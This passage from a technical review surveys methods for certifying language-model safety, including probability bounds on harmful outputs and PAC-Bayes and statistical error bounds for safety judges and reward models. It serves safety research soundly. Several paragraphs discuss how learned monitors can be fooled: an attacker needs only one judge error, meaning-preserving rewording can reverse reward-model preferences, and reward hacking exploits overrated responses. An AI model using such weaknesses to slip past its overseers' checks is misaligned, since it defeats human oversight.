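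BEAVER's 7.6-fold advantage is over a method that also proves its bounds. That method adds the exact probability of each new response to one of the totals, so drawing the same response again doesn't tighten the bounds. Someone willing to accept a small risk of error can instead count violations in a random sample. If the true rate were 10% or less, the chance of at least seven out of ten random responses breaking a rule would be below 1 in 100,000. On an average toxicity prompt, at least 68% of Gemma-3-12B's probability falls on toxic responses, so 10 or 20 samples would usually be convincing, though they wouldn't give the certainty that BEAVER does.

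BEAVER also can't show that violations are very rare, because all the unresolved probability might belong to violations. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, the unresolved part averaged 0.247 at the standard tolerance of 0.001. Lowering the tolerance to 0.0001 reduced it to 0.153 and took about five times as many forward passes. For such tasks, the bounds are far too loose to prove that fewer than one response in a million breaks the rule.

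The share of undecided prompts depends heavily on how the software samples tokens. These experiments used the language model's unaltered probabilities, but deployed systems often favour likely tokens more strongly and exclude unlikely ones. With one such configuration, the number of undecided secure-code prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9, and BEAVER needed about a quarter as many forward passes.

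### Proving only a minimum risk

Proving that a language model is risky only requires finding enough of its harmful responses. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) adds up the probabilities of all the harmful responses that its search finds. The sum is a lower bound on the probability of harm even if the search is incomplete, because any responses it missed can only increase the true probability.

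This lets them guide the search with guesswork. They take the average difference between the network's internal values on sample harmful and harmless responses, and treat it as a direction that indicates harm. The search then favours probable branches whose internal values point in that direction. As with the explanations behind compact proofs, a wrong guess weakens the bound but can't make it false.

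In one test on Llama 3.2 3B, the search generated 1,000 tokens and proved that the probability of harm was at least 4 × 10^−7. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found nothing harmful, which gave a 95% confidence interval from 0 to about 0.05. We already know that the probability is normally above zero, so a lower bound is useful only if it is large enough to matter. A test on another language model gave a bound of only about 2 × 10^−14. At a billion queries a day, a risk of that size would produce one harmful response in about 120 years.

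The method has no proved upper bound on harm, so it can never certify a prompt as safe. Suresh and colleagues wrote their own implementation of it and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, for two language models. On secure code, it certified 12 prompts as risky for one model and 13 for the other, while BEAVER certified 19 and 18. On toxicity, it certified 6 and 20, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47. However, many of these prompts often lead to violations, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for rare violations.

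If an estimate is enough, one can also sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the language model. Angell and colleagues create one by shifting the network's internal values, then weight each harmful response by how much less likely the original is to produce it. A response that is 1,000 times as likely in the unsafe version counts as 1/1,000 of a response. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from just 500 samples. But the estimate can be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of harmful response that the original can produce.

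### Model checking a shortened tree

An earlier approach applies standard tools for probabilistic systems. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) turns part of the tree into a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. At each step, the paper's tool, LLMCHECKER, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold α or it has k tokens. The remaining probability goes to a state where generation stops. Storm, an existing model checker, then answers queries in PCTL, a temporal logic with probabilities.

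One query is for the probability that the text eventually contains more male than female terms, and another is for the probability that it stays readable after every token. BEAVER could handle the second requirement too, with an oracle that goes through the finished response token by token, as its toxicity oracle does.

For the opening "The player won because", Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb examined the next five tokens from Mistral-7B. The text leaned male with probability 0.0365 and female with probability 0.0030. The chain for the first query had 255,085 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check.

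These figures are exact for the shortened tree but not for the language model. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to harmful content, with a second language model as the judge, and calculates the minimum share of the model's probability that the shortened tree covers. If the limit k never takes effect, each step keeps at least a share α of the probability, so L steps keep at least α^L. The Mistral test used α = 0.8 and five tokens, which guarantees coverage of only 0.8^5, or about 33%. The true probability of male-leaning text could therefore be anywhere from 0.0365 to about 0.71.

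A result of zero is just as inconclusive, unless the user adds the leftover probability to get an upper bound. Kapoor and colleagues label the leftover state "unknown", which serves the same purpose as BEAVER's unresolved total. In the readability test, with α = 0.6 and ten tokens, the guaranteed share is only 0.6%.

### Long responses, other prompts and wrong oracles

Most useful responses are much longer than 32 tokens. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant can lower this factor from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response, and it usually falls further as the response continues. If it stayed at 1.2, the effective number of plausible responses would be about 340 at 32 tokens and 4 × 10^39 at 500. The probability of a typical long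 response would then be far below any practical tolerance.

This affects proofs of safety more than proofs of risk, because BEAVER can sometimes detect a violation in the first few tokens but can only count a response as compliant once it is finished. Suresh and colleagues sampled chains of reasoning from a reasoning model, then verified only the short answer that follows each chain. 301 of the toxicity chains ended with a decision to refuse. BEAVER certified one of the answers to these chains as safe and nine as risky, and left the rest undecided. It certified so few as safe because a refusal can be worded in many ways, each with a probability below the tolerance.

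Each proof also covers only one prompt. Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Suresh and colleagues can draw only statistical conclusions about a whole set of prompts. From their 300 random prompts, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 46% of the secure-code prompts in the set are risky for Llama-3.3-70B. BEAVER also needs the probability of every possible next token, so outsiders can't apply it to a model they can reach only through a company's interface.

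Finally, the proof applies to the oracle's verdicts. A list of email addresses is a precise rule, but a toxicity classifier makes mistakes, and someone has to choose its threshold. In an earlier experiment with 318 prompts, Suresh and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8, and the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 243 to 201. The bounds were valid at every threshold. Measuring how often the classifier is wrong requires comparing its verdicts with human judgements on a sample of responses.

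## Certifying the error rate of a language-model judge

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes learned evaluators from programmatic verifiers, such as a test suite that runs a piece of code. BEAVER's toxicity classifier is a learned evaluator. So is a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score. A reward model usually learns from pairs of responses that people have compared, and developers then train language models to produce responses that it scores highly. Another kind of learned evaluator, the language-model judge, gives a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Companies use judges to block responses as well as to grade them.

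The specification for a judge h is short:

```
for every prompt x and response y:  h(x, y) = z(x, y)
```

where z(x, y) is the correct verdict. But nobody can write a formula for z. It exists only as a list of examples with labels, and in one of the benchmarks below each label is the majority vote of five people. Such a list can't prove anything about every response. It can support a bound on how often the judge is wrong about responses from the same source, at a chosen level of confidence.

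### Why a short description counts as evidence

Suppose a judge is wrong on 10% of 10,000 labelled examples. If its developers chose the judge before seeing the examples, its true error rate is probably close to 10%. If they trained it on those examples, the true rate may be higher, because training searches through an enormous number of possible judges and some of them will fit the sample by luck.

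PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds account for this search. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies them to safety judges. The method assigns each possible judge its own string of bits before seeing the sample. It then divides the permitted chance of a false bound, say 5%, among all the judges, giving a judge with an L-bit string a fraction 2^−L of it. If no string is the beginning of another, these fractions add up to at most 1, so the total chance of a false bound is at most 5%, whichever judge training selects. A judge with a short string gets a larger share and needs a smaller safety margin. There are few short strings, so it is unlikely that any of the judges assigned to them would fit 10,000 examples by luck.

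The bound is

```
error rate  ≤  the minimum over all λ > 0 of

     1 − exp( −( λ·r + K + ln((2 + √(2n))/β) ) / n )
     -----------------------------------------------
                    1 − exp(−λ/n)
```

- r is the judge's error rate on the sample.
- n is the number of examples in the sample.
- β is the permitted chance that the bound is false, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence.
- K is the complexity term, which grows with the length of the judge's description.
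- λ is a free parameter. The inequality holds for every λ at once, so one can pick the best value after seeing the data.

For a description of L bits, and with ⌊ ⌋ for rounding down,

```
K = ( L + ⌊log2 L⌋ + 2·⌊log2(⌊log2 L⌋ + 1)⌋ + 1 ) × ln 2
```

The terms after L are the bits needed to state the description's length. Multiplying by ln 2 converts bits into nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

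### Describing a judge in 80 bits

A full description of a judge with 8 billion weights would be far too long. But developers usually start from an existing judge, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, and adjust it to their own rules. If the original weights were fixed independently of the sample, only the adjustment counts towards L.

The standard adjustment method, LoRA, adds a pair of small trained matrices to each weight matrix. On the largest benchmark, describing its adjustments took between 0.8 and 28 million bits. Lamb and colleagues' most compact method, LoRA-GT, can learn as little as one number per layer, which determines how far to move that layer's weights in directions chosen in advance. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 has 32 layers. Each number, rounded to −1, 0 or 1, takes 2 bits, so the 32 numbers take 64. A scale shared by all the layers takes another 16, for a total of 80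 bits plus a little bookkeeping.

For L = 80, the formula gives 80 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 91 bits, so K is about 63 nats. With 10,000 examples, a 10% error rate on the sample and β = 0.05, the logarithm adds about 8. The bound is lowest at λ ≈ 3,780, where it equals 13.95%. So, with 95% confidence, the judge is wrong on at most about 14% of responses from the same source.

If each layer needed its own scale, the description would take 576 bits, and the bound would rise to about 21%. With a million bits, the bound would be 100%, which rules out no error rate.

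### Five judges and four benchmarks

The table shows LoRA-GT's results. Each cell gives the judge's error rate on separate test examples, then the proved bound, both in percent. The header gives the sample sizes.

| Judge | Egida (792) | OpenAI Moderation (1,344) | Aegis (28,984) | BeaverTails (300,567) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 16.8 / 36.7 | 15.8 / 25.8 | 17.7 / 18.6 | 16.8 / 17.4 |
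| Llama Guard 3 1B | 20.4 / 39.5 | 20.2 / 30.5 | 28.2 / 32.2 | 21.3 / 22.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 17.3 / 36.1 | 14.9 / 29.8 | 13.9 / 22.7 | 16.5 / 17.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 14.3 / 38.2 | 13.4 / 25.9 | 17.6 / 23.5 | 18.2 / 20.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 15.8 / 36.0 | 14.3 / 26.5 | 15.1 / 17.8 | 16.2 / 16.9 |

On BeaverTails, the bounds are within two percentage points of the test error. On Egida, they show that the judge does better than random guessing, but not that it is wrong less than a third of the time. The size of the original judge has little effect on the bound. On BeaverTails, the smallest judge has the same bound as one almost seven times as large.

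With ordinary LoRA, the bound on the error rate was 100% in every case, even with 300,000 examples. Yet its judges were more accurate than LoRA-GT's, with test errors between 8% and 15%, so a developer who wants this certificate has to accept a less accurate judge. Lamb and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as generally slight, but on Aegis the smaller Llama Guard's error rate was 11.8% with LoRA and 28.2% with LoRA-GT.

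The certificate also assumes that the original judge did not learn from the sample. The benchmarks are public, and Lamb and colleagues say only that they are not aware of any overlap between them and the judge's training data.

### Setting examples aside

A simpler method is to keep some labelled examples out of training and test the finished judge on them. Because the judge doesn't depend on the test sample, K disappears from the formula and the logarithm shrinks to ln(1/β), about 3. In the example above, the same 10% error rate on about 420 held-out examples would give a bound of 14%, and on 1,000 it would give 12.5%. The bound assumes that the held-out examples come from the same source as future responses, and that nobody uses them to choose between judges.

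Lamb and colleagues compared the PAC-Bayes and held-out bounds on their benchmarks. When they held out only a tiny share of the data, the PAC-Bayes bound was better by up to 27 percentage points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bound became the better one when they held out around 10% of the data on these two benchmarks and 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within three points of each other.

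PAC-Bayes is therefore most useful when a developer has so few labels that training needs all of them. Lamb and colleagues add that a held-out bound can't show why a judge generalizes, because it is the same for a simple judge and a complicated one that make the same number of errors. This limitation matters to researchers, but not to a user who only wants to know the error rate.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

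Sometimes the question is how often a language model fails, and the judge is only the measuring instrument. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, a paper from January, use a small set of human labels to measure the judge's mistakes and then correct for them. They need two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad responses that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good responses that it flags. The share of all responses that it flags is then

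```
flagged share = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × failure rate
```

Suppose a developer wants to show that a language model fails less than 25% of the time. People label 100 responses and find 20 failures. The judge flags 18 of those 20, so its true positive rate is about 90%. It also flags 8 of the other 80, so its false positive rate is about 10%. If the language model failed exactly 25% of the time, the judge would flag 10% + (90% − 10%) × 25% = 30% of its responses.

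The judge must flag well under 30% of responses, because 100 labels give only rough estimates of the two rates. If the judge then grades 10,000 new responses, Feng and colleagues' formula lowers the threshold to 25%, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 19%. If the developer knew the two rates exactly, the threshold would be just over 29%. Nearly all of the drop from 30% comes from having so few human labels, so having the judge grade more responses would hardly help.

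A test that uses a mediocre judge can be less powerful than one that uses only human labels. If the language model's true failure rate is 20%, the judge in this example makes the test slightly more powerful than it would be with the 100 human labels alone, but a judge with a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 15% would make it less powerful.

Feng and colleagues' theorem limits the chance of certifying a bad language model to 5% plus an error term that shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, although they describe the guarantee as valid for finite samples. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when the human-labelled set is extremely small or when failures are rare, as they often are in safety testing. The method also assumes that the judge's true and false positive rates are the same on the new responses as on the labelled ones.

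### Letting the judge abstain

A judge can also lower its error rate by leaving hard cases to people. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), the judge decides whether answers to factual questions are right. The system accepts the verdict if the judge's uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise the judge searches the web and tries again, and if it is still too uncertain, it abstains.

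The guarantee comes from a set of questions with known answers. For a given pair of thresholds, one counts the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, then calculates the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact upper limit on the error rate. For example, 40 errors among 500 accepted verdicts give an observed rate of 8% and a 95% upper limit of about 10.3%. This limit exceeds a target of 10%, so the thresholds would have to be stricter.

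This table shows the share of verdicts that the system accepted at three error limits, with Qwen3-14B as the judge.

| Questions | Answers by Qwen3-8B: 5% / 10% / 20% limit | Answers by Llama-3.1-70B: 5% / 10% / 20% limit |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 21% / 78% / 100% | 12% / 46% / 100% |
| PopQA | 19% / 89% / 100% | 0% / 4% / 77% |
| HotpotQA | 2% / 26% / 86% | 0% / 7% / 53% |
| Natural Questions | 0% / 5% / 81% | 0% / 5% / 51% |

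At a limit of 5%, people would still have to check most of the answers. The larger language model's answers are also harder to judge.

The average error stayed at or below the limit in all 32 combinations of judge, language model and question set. But the theorem covers thresholds chosen in advance, while the standard procedure tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the pair that accepts the most verdicts. Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for this search. In the main experiments, another language model decided which answers were right by comparing them with reference answers, so an "error" is a disagreement with that model.

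The search results can change too. Three months later, the same queries returned largely different pages, but with the old thresholds, the error rate stayed below the limit on the two question sets that were retested.

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers judges that pick the best of up to 20 responses. The system first draws up a shortlist that has a probability of at least 1 − α of containing the response people prefer. It then picks a response from the shortlist if the judge is confident enough to keep the error rate within the shortlist below ε, and otherwise abstains. When it does pick, its choice agrees with people at least (1 − ε)(1 − α) of the time, which is 81% if both limits are 10%. But the shortlist's guarantee is an average over all questions, including those on which the system abstains. To combine the two guarantees, Li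 and colleagues have to assume that the shortlist is at least as reliable when the judge is more confident. They support this assumption with experiments but don't prove it.

All these methods treat the labelled examples as independent, or nearly so. Evaluations of AI agents often break this assumption, because several agents attempt the same task and tend to succeed or fail together. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied 512 attempts at 32 web tasks. The attempts carried about as much information as 39 independent ones. A standard certificate allowed the judge to decide 98% of the attempts with an error limit of 20%. When Gan and colleagues redrew the set of tasks at random, the error exceeded the limit 17.5% of the time, although the certificate should have kept this to at most 5%. They could not reproduce the failure in simulations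 where they knew the true error rate, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

The paper's method tests each threshold on many random resamples of whole tasks. With an error limit of 10%, it let a small judge reject 30% of attempts on a tool-use benchmark and 59% on a web benchmark without human review. It exceeded its limit in at most 1% of simulated trials, but the method is approximate. The approximation improves with the number of tasks, and no theorem covers small samples.

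### What an average leaves out

A PAC-Bayes certificate applies to one source of prompts and responses, so it no longer holds if the developer changes the language model, its system prompt, its sampling settings or the mix of users. Lamb and colleagues point out that renewing the certificate for an unchanged judge takes only one pass over a new labelled sample. But the judge has never trained on that sample, so the simpler held-out bound would apply and be tighter.

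This problem arises constantly with reward models, because each training update changes the language model's responses, as Zhang and colleagues note in their survey. Training also reinforces responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. A certificate issued before training is therefore weak evidence of the reward model's error rate on the responses produced afterwards.

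An average error rate also doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistakes. If 1% of responses are harmful, a judge that labels every response safe has an error rate of 1%. One could certify the error rate on harmful responses separately, but that would require enough labelled examples of them.

The bound also doesn't cover the worst input. At 14%, the judge may be wrong about one response in seven, and someone trying to get a harmful response past it needs to find only one of those errors. Egida consists of attempts to trick language models into giving harmful answers, so its certificates cover an average over known attacks, but not new kinds of attack, which come from a different source. Ample evidence shows that learned evaluators can be misled, and *reWordBench (2025)* found that even rewording that keeps the meaning can reverse a reward model's preference.

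### Is there a worst-case proof for a reward model?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published worst-case proof for a complete reward model. A suitable requirement could be stated without defining quality. Like local robustness, it would require that no permitted rewording of two responses changes which one gets the higher score. The main obstacle is model size, since even the best verifiers leave many queries unsolved on transformers thousands of times smaller than the smallest judge in the table above.

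Several results are similar in name or method. *VeriBound (2026)* gives PAC-Bayes bounds for process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning, but these bounds also apply to averages. *From Axioms to Algorithms (2025)* proves in Lean that reward models of a certain form rank responses consistently, so that if A ranks above B and B above C, A also ranks above C. This holds for every input, but it also holds for any system that ranks responses by a single score, even one that gives harmful responses the highest scores.

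*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2026)* calculates how far the weights in a reward model's last layer can change before the model scores a better-than-average response as worse than average. The proof covers changes to those weights, not to the text. The paper relies on sampling to assess the effect of random noise in the input.

Proofs about changes to the input exist for simpler evaluators, such as the text classifiers that *NLP Verification (2024)* verified with Marabou. The method converts a sentence and several variants of it into lists of numbers, encloses them in a geometric shape, and checks that every point in the shape gets the same label. The proof doesn't cover a rewording whose numbers fall outside the shape.

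*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models (2025)* comes closest to a proof for a large judge. It certifies a detector of harmful requests built on OpenAI's GPT-4o by running the detector on randomly altered copies of each request. On average, the verdict provably stays the same under changes to about two tokens. Each guarantee applies to a single request and doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request.
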